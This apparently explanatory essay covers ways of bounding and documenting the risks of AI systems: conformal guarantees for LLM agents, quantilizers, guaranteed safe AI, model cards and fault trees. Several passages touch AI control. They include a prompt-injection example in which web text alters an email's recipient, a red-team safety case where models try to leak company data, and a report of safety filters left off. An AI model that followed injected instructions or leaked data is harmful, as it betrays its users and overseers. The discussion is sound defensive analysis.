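The extra 1 counts the next, unlabelled answer as an error. If that answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 answers in the combined set, so its expected loss is no more than the set's average. The argument also depends on the number of errors never falling as the threshold rises, which is true here because a higher threshold only lets more answers through. The guarantee holds even if the risk score is poor, but the shop would then have to send more answers to its staff.

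*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI agents that operate a phone. One model proposes each tap or swipe, and another scores the risk of carrying it out. If the score is above the threshold, a third model stops the action, asks the user to confirm it, or tells the agent to reconsider. One set of experiments used 1,075 calibration cases and a 5% budget, so the formula allows at most 52 harmful actions in the calibration set.

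On 150 tasks designed to involve harmful actions, the system with a harm budget handled 79.8% correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, an unguarded agent. Its harm rate was 4.37%, slightly higher than AutoGLM's 3.58%. A budget only caps harm, so a system can stay within it and still cause more harm than one with no safeguard.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees less than that, because it divides harmful actions by all proposed actions, including those the system blocked. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

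Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, make this difference explicit. They study chains of language models in which a cheap model answers if it is confident and otherwise passes the question on. If one model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% among the answers it gave but 2% among all questions. The second figure can be added across models to give the total risk, but a customer who has received an answer needs the first. Like a Seldonian algorithm, their method certifies the chain on separate data and switches to a fallback if certification fails. The risk budget in their main comparison was 45%, so the guarantee is weak even though it is rigorous.

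### What an average can hide

The standard conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the method to translating English into formal logic, notes that the risk in a particular case can therefore exceed the budget. It also notes that n calibration cases can't certify a rate below 1/(n + 1). A 1% budget thus needs at least 99 cases. That is fewer than the 299 clean trials needed for a 95% bound below 1%, because the conformal guarantee is weaker.

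*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows that a system can meet its target on average and still miss it in individual runs. With the standard method and a 10% target, a small model's average error rate on a science test fell from 12.6% to 7.0%, and the model still answered 84.9% of the questions. But the risk exceeded the target in 11% of runs, above the study's limit of 5%. Anyone who needs the particular system they install to meet its target needs a bound that holds with high probability.

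An average over different kinds of output can also hide failures in a dangerous kind. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, consider agents that fill in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and text of an email. Text from an untrusted web page may influence what the email says but should never affect who receives it. If one budget covers the whole command, the many harmless fields can hide rare failures in the recipient field. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own threshold and budget. The shop could set a stricter budget for advice about electrical safety than for advice about colours.

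Stricter budgets force a system to decline more often. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is an error rate of α among the cases it answers. If it answers a share p, then even if it gets everything else wrong,

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

so it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the example of a large model that has an average error of 24% when it picks out names in news text. To reach 10%, it must decline at least 15.6% of inputs, however good its risk score is. A smaller model with an average error of 42% must decline at least 35.6%.

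Kotte also tested transfers, in which the calibration data come from one dataset and the new cases from another. The error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and methods that adjusted the threshold as new cases came in did no better. A monitor that received the true result after every case correctly certified none of the 16.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found a similar weakness in a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answer. When they calibrated the method on one model's text and applied it to another's, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. With strict targets, the method often removed every claim. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so a shop that relied on this measure could meet its target even if customers received empty answers.

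### Quantilizers

The methods so far need someone to recognise a failure. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a guarantee that limits harms nobody has listed or measured. It relies on a trusted distribution of actions, such as the front pages that the shop's own staff would design. A quantilizer ranks these actions by a proxy and keeps the best fraction q. It then picks one of them at random, weighted by its probability in the trusted distribution, whereas a maximiser would always take the highest-scoring action.

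Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer either drops an action or divides its probability by q, so

Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q for every action a

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of the staff's front pages would promote a charger that catches fire. With q = 0.1, the chance that the quantilizer picks such a page is at most one in 1,000, even if the proxy scores it highest.

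The same argument applies to a nonsense answer with a one-in-a-million probability, which a penalty on KL divergence can fail to suppress. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give that answer with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

The price is weaker optimisation. The table assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed across the trusted actions.

| Fraction kept, q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the trusted average | Most that any expected cost can grow |
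|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Each further tenfold cut in q multiplies the bound on cost by ten but brings a smaller gain in the score.

The bound depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If the shop replaces its staff with a model that imitates them, the model may sometimes produce pages that no employee would. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. At a rate of one dangerous page in 1,000, a shop that generates 1,000 pages daily will produce about one dangerous page a day. If the system quantilizes three steps of a plan separately with q = 0.1, a harmful plan can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

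### From the proxy to the goal

A quantilizer's bound applies to any cost, including harm to the goal itself. Test results, Seldonian constraints and conformal budgets cover only what someone has measured. If that is a proxy, the goal can fail in two ways, because the proxy may fail or it may pass and be wrong:

P(goal fails) ≤ P(proxy fails) + P(proxy passes and goal fails)

Suppose the shop guarantees that at most 1% of its assistant's answers fail the automatic checks on stock, price and limescale. Suppose also that 4% of answers pass these checks but still mislead the customer. At most 5% of answers are then misleading, but the guarantee covers only the 1% that may fail the checks. Lowering the guaranteed limit to 0.1% would only reduce the bound on misleading answers to 4.1%.

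To estimate the 4%, the shop has to observe the goal directly, for example by phoning customers whose answers passed the checks and finding out whether the advice was right. If it reached 300 of them at random and none had been misled, it could replace the 4% with an upper bound of about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the guarantee on the checks also holds with 95% confidence, both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, since each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

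The estimate can go out of date when the shop changes the assistant. Training the assistant to pass the checks may make it fail them less often but mislead customers more often, as Goodhart's law predicts. The shop therefore has to make its calls after training and repeat them after each later change.

The labels in the calibration data determine what a conformal guarantee covers. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had a language model write biographies of 682 people, using 632 for calibration and 50 for testing in each of ten random splits. GPT-4o scored the claims, and the system declined to answer unless it had a response whose combined score passed a threshold. The share of responses without a false claim met every target they tried. But the labels came from GPT-5.4, which was given each person's Wikipedia article. The guarantee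 therefore applies to what GPT-5.4 labeled as true and does not cover its labeling mistakes.

Better labels bring the guarantee closer to the goal, although agreement with human raters is still only a proxy for a good answer. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) filters a model's responses with an automatic toxicity score but sets the threshold using human ratings. The guarantee then applies to the human ratings, however badly the automatic score matches them. In the experiments, though, another model stood in for the human raters. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a model judge decide only when its confidence is high enough. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases.

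### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees than sampling can provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with three things:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
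- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the safety specification in that world model. The proof may establish a bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

In Jackson's terms, the world model contains the environment assumptions, and the safety specification is a requirement because it describes the world. Suppose the shop wants its front page never to promote a product under official recall. Its world model could include the assumption that every recall notice reaches the shop's database within an hour. Given that assumption, a verifier could prove that the ranking code leaves out any product recalled more than an hour ago. The shop would need a mathematical model of its customers to prove that most buyers will be happy with their kettles.

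Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always obey a given set of rules. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a standard result about what programs can determine about other programs. Jilk accepts that developers may still prove that a particular agent obeys the rules. They could also install a small, verified program that checks each action before the agent takes it, which would keep working as the agent learned. But checking actions doesn't guarantee the consequences people care about, and Jilk considers attempts to guarantee outcomes in the physical world futile.

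Young's *What is Harm?* (2025) argues that nobody can specify harm completely. Chemotherapy can be harmful in palliative care and beneficial when a cure is possible. A hospital that must choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries cannot decide by defining harm more carefully, because people disagree about how to compare the two. Young also offers a theorem that the information a specification contains about harm is always less than the total uncertainty about what is harmful. The theorem is weaker than the examples because its proof assumes the point in dispute. It assumes that a specification must miss part of what is harmful because harm is defined outside it. If everyone agreed that harm meant a temperature above 60°C, a specification could capture it in full.

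Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that they only need to build one agent that comes with a proof, not verify every possible agent. They can also rule out particular harms, such as promoting recalled products, without a complete definition of harm. For the physical world, they can use cautious models that allow for a range of possibilities, then monitor the system and switch it to a safe fallback if events contradict the model.

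This answers Jilk's theorem and much of Young's argument, as long as nobody presents a proof about particular harms as a proof of safety in general. It only partly answers the objection about the physical world. A monitor can detect only departures it can observe, and it may detect them too late. If its world model contained the false assumption about aircraft wheels, a verifier could approve braking software that fails when the plane aquaplanes. The two-term bound also applies here. A proof can reduce the first term to zero, but the second term includes every harm that the specification omits or the model gets wrong.

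The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. By late 2026, guarantees for a general AI system acting among people were still a research aim. The approach is easier to apply to software, because a programming language can have exact rules that serve as the world model. Outside that programme, *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) describes a design in which AI agents write a formal specification, the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A small trusted program checks the proof, and people review perhaps 25 lines of specification instead of 5,000 lines of code.

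Hickey reports that, on five software components, having an agent specify and verify its own code cost up to 2.9 times as much as having it only write the code, and less than 1.4 times as much on three of them. These figures come from one model with three runs per condition. Other parts of the design, including a verified checker for the proofs, are still proposals, and the estimate that the design would cut human review by more than 90% is untested.

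The design also checks for specifications that are easy to satisfy because they guarantee nothing. One check requires an example that meets all the specification's conditions, since contradictory conditions would make any proof succeed. Another inserts bugs into the code and confirms that the proof then fails. A third derives test cases from the original plain-English request and checks that the specification implies them. These checks can expose an empty or careless specification, but a person still has to read its 25 lines and decide whether they describe what the software is for.

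## Stating what a system does and does not achieve

People can judge whether a specification matches the software's purpose only if someone has written that purpose down. The shop's ranking rule refers to confidence bounds and verified buyers, so a new engineer who saw only the rule would have to guess that it is meant to help customers find products they will be glad they bought. A statement of limits states the goal alongside the rule and explains how far the rule may depart from it.

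### What to write down

A useful statement has six parts: the original goal, the proxy, the accuracy assumption that connects them, the conditions of use, the measured performance, and what the designers did not or could not measure.

A statement of what a system achieves should include the goal, even though nobody can check it, because readers need it to judge the proxy. Lawmakers face the same problem when they regulate a technology through a proxy term, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that they state a rule's purpose clearly in its text. One of its cases is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed partly to stop people making digital copies of digital copies of music. The Act covered devices that copy "digital musical recordings", a term that excluded files on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player,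 an appeals court held that the Act did not apply, while noting that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". A Senate report had set out the purpose, but the court followed the Act's wording. A written purpose can therefore help people notice that a proxy has failed, but somebody still has to change the rule.

Performance figures mean little without the conditions of use. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a program that looks for stop signs in 1,000 images, 200 of which contain one. It returns 400 images, 190 of which have a sign. It has therefore found 95% of the images with a sign, but more than half of the images it returned have none. If people check the results before using them to train another model, the program performs well, because they have only 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. In a driverless car, where nobody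 has time to check, the same program would cause frequent unnecessary stops and perhaps rear-end collisions.

Designers can also overlook a condition because it held everywhere they collected data. Kästner's *Gathering Requirements* describes a smartwatch that detects falls. Its developers trained it on data from one network of homes for elderly people. A fall on a plush carpet in someone's own home may produce a different pattern of movement.

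A short statement for the shop could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rank highly the products that most buyers will be glad they bought, three months after delivery. |
| Proxy | The lower 95% confidence bound on the share of surveyed buyers who answer yes, over the past twelve months. |
| Accuracy assumption | If two products have at least 400 answers each, and their true shares of glad buyers differ by more than 10 percentage points, the better product ranks higher. |
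| Conditions of use | Household goods that have been on sale for at least six months. Not for new products, for judging safety, or for advising a particular customer. |
| Measured performance | In September 2026, staff phoned 200 buyers of the ten top-ranked kettles and 200 buyers of the kettles ranked 41 to 50. In the first group 84% were glad, and in the second 71%. |
| Not measured | Whether products last beyond three months. Whether sellers pay buyers to answer yes. |
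| Impossible to measure | Which product a particular customer would have liked best. |

The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the calls are good evidence that the top ten kettles are better on average than those ranked 41 to 50. They are weaker evidence for the accuracy assumption, which is about pairs of individual products. To test that assumption, the shop would have to phone many more buyers of each kettle.

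The last two rows are separate because spending more money would help the shop with only one of them. The shop could find out how long kettles last, for example by paying to repeat the survey after two years, but it couldn't find out how a customer would have felt about the kettles she never bought, however much it spent.

### Whether to delete a goal that nobody can verify

Many requirements engineers would object to the first row of the table. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, lists verifiability among the characteristics of a good requirement. CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, guidance on responsible AI (RAI) from Australia's national science agency, advises giving every RAI requirement specific acceptance criteria that a person or machine can check later. If nobody can determine whether the system meets a requirement, the team should revise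 or remove it.

This rule makes sense because a tester can only guess whether a system "ranks products by what customers like", and a supplier can claim it does with little risk of being contradicted. But CSIRO concedes that the rule is hard to apply to intangible requirements, such as respect for human-centred values. A team that removes every goal it can't verify may therefore lose some of its most important ones.

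The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, under Measure 1.1 of its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, *Measure*). The accompanying guidance advises them to justify each omission and record the metrics they considered but did not use. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. If a team deletes an unmeasured risk from its documents, readers may assume that it is low. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

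Kästner argues that writing down the weaker claim "forces us to think about mitigations". "Forces" is too strong, because a team can write down an assumption and do nothing about it, but writing it down can help. For example, some users of the smartwatch are embarrassed about falling and may tell it that they did not fall. The system then records a false alarm, and its developers may later train it on the wrong label. Once the developers have written down that they rely on honest answers, they can offer separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now".

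Suppose the designers of the hospital algorithm that predicted medical costs had begun with the requirement "give places to the patients with the greatest health needs". Nobody can observe need directly, so they could have replaced this requirement with "predict next year's medical costs", which is easy to check. The algorithm would have passed, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal costs. A reviewer who read only the new requirement would have had no reason to ask whether the Black patients were sicker.

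CSIRO's rule also allows the designers to revise the requirement. They could have replaced need with the number of active chronic conditions, which would have given many more places in the programme to Black patients. But they would have had to keep the original goal in mind to see why this was a better revision than cost. Documenting that the score does not measure health needs would not have changed which patients were in the programme unless it had prompted someone to compare the health of patients with equal scores.

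Berry's approach keeps the unverifiable goal and pairs it with measurable criteria. In the stop sign example, the requirement is still to return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would. Nobody can turn that into an exact test, so the specification consists of measures, their acceptable values, and the context needed to interpret them. Berry accepts that the final decision then requires engineering judgement. For instance, the team may have to decide what to do if one measure just misses its threshold while all the others pass.

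This arrangement is best for the shop and compatible with CSIRO's rule, which applies only to the specification. Testers get a list they can check, and everyone else can see what the list is for. The shop should still make the goal as clear as it can. Keeping "true customer preference" in the first row would have left it unclear whose judgement counts and given readers little to compare the proxy with.

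### Four documents that state limits

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short reports that accompany trained models. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for systems that keep learning after release. AI laboratories publish system cards for major models and products. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use.

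| Document | Main readers | Expected contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers deciding whether to use a model | Intended and unsuitable uses, test data and metrics, results for different groups, caveats |
| Reward Report | Designers, regulators and people affected by a learning system | What the system optimises and why, how the designers measure it, feedback effects they expect, a log of changes |
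| System card | Organisations adopting a system, researchers and policymakers | No common template, but usually capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and known weaknesses |
| Instructions for use | Deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system in their work | Contents set by law, including purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight |

A system card covers more than the trained model and, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), can include a model card. The paper describes the section on limitations and biases as perhaps the most useful part for adopters, because it helps them find controls that reduce the risk. Meta has published 22 system cards on the AI behind Facebook and Instagram, including how it ranks feeds and search results, and these systems have much in common with the shop's.

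A model card is a poor place to state the accuracy assumption if the proxy comes from a judge or a rubric. *Position* (2026) compares documentation formats and rates model cards as giving only limited information about scorers and annotators. The shop could publish a model card with an excellent score for its kettle assistant, and readers might never learn that the rubric gave no credit for brevity. A Reward Report fits better because it explains why the designers chose the reward. Designers also update a Reward Report as the system changes, so it suits a ranking whose results affect the next round of data.

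The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a provider's instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics behind it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must describe human oversight, maintenance and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

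Article 13 does not explicitly require providers to explain why the accuracy metric suits the system's purpose, or to state what they could not measure. If the hospital algorithm counted as high-risk, its provider could truthfully report that it predicted cost with similar accuracy for Black and White patients. The duty to describe foreseeable risks to fundamental rights might still reveal the problem, but only if the provider had looked beyond cost.

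No provider has to comply with Article 13 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

- Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Systems that fall under the product safety laws listed in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

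The shop would probably not have to follow Article 13 for its ranking. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives marking exams, assessing loan applications and assisting in surgery as examples of high-risk uses, and these have far more serious consequences than the order in which a shop lists kettles.

### How well developers state limits

According to *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), developers document intended uses in almost all model cards, but they discuss limitations or inappropriate uses less often. None of the model cards studied discussed trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, although ethical guidelines often do.

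Readers may also struggle to find the limits that developers do state. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. They also scored the documentation of 50 models, giving 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

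Some public information about a model is missing from its model card. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The model cards contained no evidence for 55% of the 520 combinations, and following references to papers and other documents reduced this to 34%. For example, none of the cards had Hugging Face's carbon emissions field filled in, even though technical papers contained information about emissions. The audit covers sourcing rather than performance, so it is only indirect evidence about limits. Still, a developer who reads only the card could miss a limit in the same way.

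System cards have similar problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited what the latest system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. All three companies publish relevant results, and OpenAI reported a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra, an unwelcome finding of the kind a statement of limits should include. But Anthropic defines and measures the key concepts differently, so readers can't easily compare the companies.

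These audits are good evidence that documents are inconsistent and incomplete, but much weaker evidence about whether the stated limits are correct. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that its completeness scores reflect how adequate the reporting is, not how thorough the evaluation was. A benchmark can score well even if its documents omit information found only in the records of how the evaluation was done. To find out whether stated limits are accurate, researchers would have to compare them with how the systems later failed.

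### When a limit is only a disclaimer

A common objection is that developers state limits to protect themselves. A company writes that its assistant "may make mistakes", and when a customer follows bad advice, the company replies that it warned her. Providers could be tempted to do the same under the AI Act, which will require deployers to use high-risk systems according to the instructions. A provider could fill those instructions with warnings and blame the deployer for ignoring one.

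A general warning such as "may make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives a customer no reason to trust one answer more than another. A shop that uses an AI assistant to answer customers could instead tell its staff that 12 of 300 test answers about phone chargers gave the wrong voltage, and that they should check the voltage before sending such an answer. The staff would then know where the assistant fails, how often, and what they can do about it.

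A warning about a system's limits must be precise, and it must also reach someone who can act on it. Someone sorting images can act on the fact that half of them contain no stop sign, but a passenger in a driverless car cannot. The crew in Warsaw could have used an exact description of the braking logic when they planned the landing, but it would have been little help during the nine seconds between the two landing gears touching down, because they could not override the lock.

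NIST holds that everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying a system shares responsibility for it. This makes practical sense because developers often don't know how people will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their use creates risks the developer never considered. NIST also expects that having to document residual risk, the risk that remains after measures to reduce it, will lead providers to consider the risks more fully. Documenting an unacceptable risk is not enough, and NIST says that development and deployment should stop until people can manage it.

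The shop's statement includes some limits that customers can act on and some that they can't. Customers who know that the survey stops at three months can look for a kettle with a long warranty. But they can't do anything about sellers who pay buyers to answer yes, so publishing that limit is only a disclaimer unless the shop also does something about it.

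## Turning stated limits into mitigations and risk estimates

The shop can't stop sellers from wanting to pay buyers for a "yes", but it can hide buyers' contact details from sellers, delete suspicious answers, or refund customers misled into buying a bad kettle. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how often bribery happens and how much harm it does.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* describes a procedure in which designers identify the obstacles to each goal, assess how likely and severe they are, and resolve those that matter. A written list of limits makes this easier, because negating an assumption turns it into an obstacle. For example, "reviews are honest" becomes "some reviews are fake", and "reviews are current" becomes "some reviews are out of date".

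For the assessment, each goal has a required probability of success, which may come from customers, a regulator or a standard. The designers estimate the actual probability from the obstacles and judge severity by the difference:

shortfall = required probability − estimated probability

If the shop wants 98% of its listings not to mislead customers and estimates that 97.4% meet this standard, the shortfall is 0.6 percentage points. The shop then chooses a response, estimates again, and records the risk that remains.

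### Responses to an obstacle

Weakening the goal is one way to deal with an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several others, and the table shows how they apply when sellers pay buyers to answer yes.

| Response | What the designers do | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the goal | Serve the higher goal in a way that avoids the obstacle | Rank products by how few customers return them |
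| Prevent | Add a goal that the obstacle never occurs | Hide buyers' contact details from sellers |
| Reduce | Make the obstacle rarer, often by changing people's incentives | Fine sellers who pay for answers |
| Restore | Bring the goal back after the obstacle has occurred | Delete the bribed answers and recalculate the ranking |
| Mitigate weakly | Make sure that a lesser version of the goal holds | Show suspicious products without a rank |
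| Mitigate strongly | Make sure that the parent goal holds even though this one fails | Refund customers who regret the purchase |
| Accept | Do nothing | Ignore bribery for products that hardly sell |

Strong mitigation can work even when the obstacle is unavoidable. If a mine floods because its pump can't keep up with a sudden flow of water, an alarm that gets the miners out in time still achieves the parent goal that nobody drowns. In the shop, the parent goal could be that no customer is stuck with a product she regrets buying. A refund achieves that even if the ranking was wrong.

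Cailliau and van Lamsweerde add a condition that is easy to overlook. The obstacle must not also defeat the response:

{O, Dom} ⊭ ¬C

O and Dom are the obstacle and the known facts, as before, and C is the new goal the designers have added. An emergency pump that runs on the mine's main power supply won't work during a power cut. Similarly, a refund doesn't help a customer who discovers the fault after the deadline for returns.

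When two responses cost about the same, van Lamsweerde and Letier favour the one that resolves more obstacles. They also warn that a response can interfere with other goals. Hiding contact details, for example, may stop an honest seller from warning buyers about a faulty plug. Designers therefore have to check the new goals, too, for conflicts and obstacles.

### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

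A new computer system for dispatching ambulances in London failed twice in October and November 1992. The service was supposed to mobilise an ambulance within three minutes of a call, choosing one that could reach the patient within another 11 minutes. To choose a suitable ambulance, the software needed data on where the ambulances were and which crews were free. An automatic tracking system supplied the locations, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle.

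Both sources were proxies. The recorded location could differ from the real one, a crew could press the wrong button, and a terminal could fail to transmit its status. According to the official inquiry, such errors led the software to make poor allocations in October, and the resulting warning messages piled up faster than staff could deal with them. This backlog made the records even less accurate.

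Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry's report, negated each of the lowest-level goals, and worked out what could make each negation true. For instance, an ambulance might fail to arrive in time because its crew changed destination, or because it broke down, met traffic or got lost. They then compared these obstacles with what had happened in 1992. Their list covered the reported problems, notably the inaccurate data, and many others that had not occurred.

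This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the analysts already knew how the system had failed. In a fairer test, analysts who had not read about the failures would try to find the obstacles from the original plans. The analysis also works at the level of goals, so it is a poor way to find coding mistakes such as the one to which the inquiry traced the November failure, a programming error that gradually used up a server's memory.

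The case is more useful for comparing responses. One obstacle was that a crew at a station sometimes took a mobilisation order meant for another ambulance. Van Lamsweerde and Letier consider several responses:

- The crew could report the switch to the radio operator, who would update the records. This mitigates the obstacle but relies on a busy crew to report it.
- A device could stop an ambulance from leaving unless its own terminal had received the order, which would prevent the switch.
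- The printed order could leave out the location, so that only the right ambulance's terminal showed where to go. This would be dangerous if terminals often broke down.
- The station's crews could choose which ambulance to send. The software would then no longer need to name one.

Some responses deal with several obstacles at once. A goal of keeping the availability data accurate would cover both wrong entries on the terminals and failed transmissions. If the city were divided into areas, fewer crews would get lost in unfamiliar streets. London's original system used such areas, the system that failed did not, and its replacement used them again.

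### A fault tree for the shop

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call their tree of obstacles a goal-based fault tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add. If several causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided each one is the probability of that cause given the causes already counted.

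The shop has to rank some products by their reviews because those products have too few survey answers. The unwanted event is that misleading reviews leave a customer stuck with a product she regrets buying. The figures are invented.

| Event | Calculation | Share of listings |
|---|---|---|
| A listing has fake reviews | Estimate | 3% |
| It has fake reviews and the filter misses them | 3% × 20% | 0.6% |
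| Stale reviews make a listing misleading | Estimate | 2% |
| Either problem misleads customers | 0.6% + 2% | 2.6% |
| A problem misleads customers and free returns don't repair the harm | 2.6% × 10% | 0.26% |

The filter catches 80% of the listings with fake reviews, and free returns fix 90% of the remaining cases. Adding 0.6% and 2% slightly overstates the total, because a few listings may have both problems.

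The tree shows that the shop should spend its money on stale reviews first. Halving that problem would reduce misleading listings from 2.6% to 1.6%, which is enough to meet the 98% target. Raising the filter's catch rate from 80% to 90% would reduce them only to 2.3%. A team that found fake reviews more offensive could easily have improved the filter first.

The tree includes only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The shop also makes an unwritten assumption that customers who write reviews have much the same opinions as those who don't. If this is false for another 5% of listings, the share of misleading listings rises to 7.6%, and 0.76% remain after returns, almost three times the original estimate. Leaving the assumption out of the tree sets its probability of being false to zero without anyone having to justify that figure.

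Multiplying the rates can also give the wrong risk. If a fake-reviewed kettle tends to break after the return deadline, refunds may repair only half of those cases, making the residual risk 0.6% × 50% + 2% × 10% = 0.5%. The risk to customers also differs from the share of listings, because fake reviews are meant to increase sales. If misleading listings sell three times as much as the others, 2.6% of listings account for about 7.4% of purchases.

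The filter must also be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the AI company Anthropic's filters, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on its contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026. If the shop's filter skipped a tenth of listings, its overall catch rate would fall from 80% to 72%, and the share of listings that mislead customers through fake reviews would rise from 0.6% to 0.84%. Testing the filter on the other nine tenths would not reveal the drop.

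### Safety cases and their defeaters

Engineers can use a fault tree to estimate a risk, but they still have to argue that the estimate is sound and the risk acceptable. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated limits become the argument's assumptions. A reason to doubt any part of the argument is called a defeater.

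Suppose the shop claims that misleading reviews leave customers stuck on at most 0.5% of its listings, and offers the fault tree as evidence. A defeater could undermine this argument in different ways. New data could contradict the claim by showing that the real figure is 2%. An auditor could find that the 80% catch rate came from a test with obviously fake reviews, which would make the evidence unreliable. Or the tree could be accurate for kettles but no longer support the claim because the shop has started selling phone chargers. Writing down the conditions of use makes that last problem much easier to notice.

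In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and could leak sensitive data. A red team, playing the attacker, builds models that deliberately try to leak data in an imitation of the workplace. The company then uses the results to draw conclusions about the real workplace. The argument has three main assumptions: the red team's models are as good at leaking data as the real agent could be, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the imitation, and the developers extrapolate cautiously. The imitation workplace is also a proxy, and the second assumption is its accuracy assumption.

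System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to look for defeaters. Nancy Leveson developed it for accidents that can occur even if every component works as designed, like the late braking in Warsaw. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these failures, such as an out-of-date map that leads a dispatcher to send the wrong ambulance.

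In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to the scenario from Korbak and colleagues. He listed unsafe control actions, examined how some of them could arise, and found causal factors that a less structured analysis might miss. The system was hypothetical, so the study can't show how often those factors would cause a leak. It supports using STPA alongside a safety case, because the people who write a safety case are badly placed to notice their own assumptions.

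### When the law accepts a residual risk

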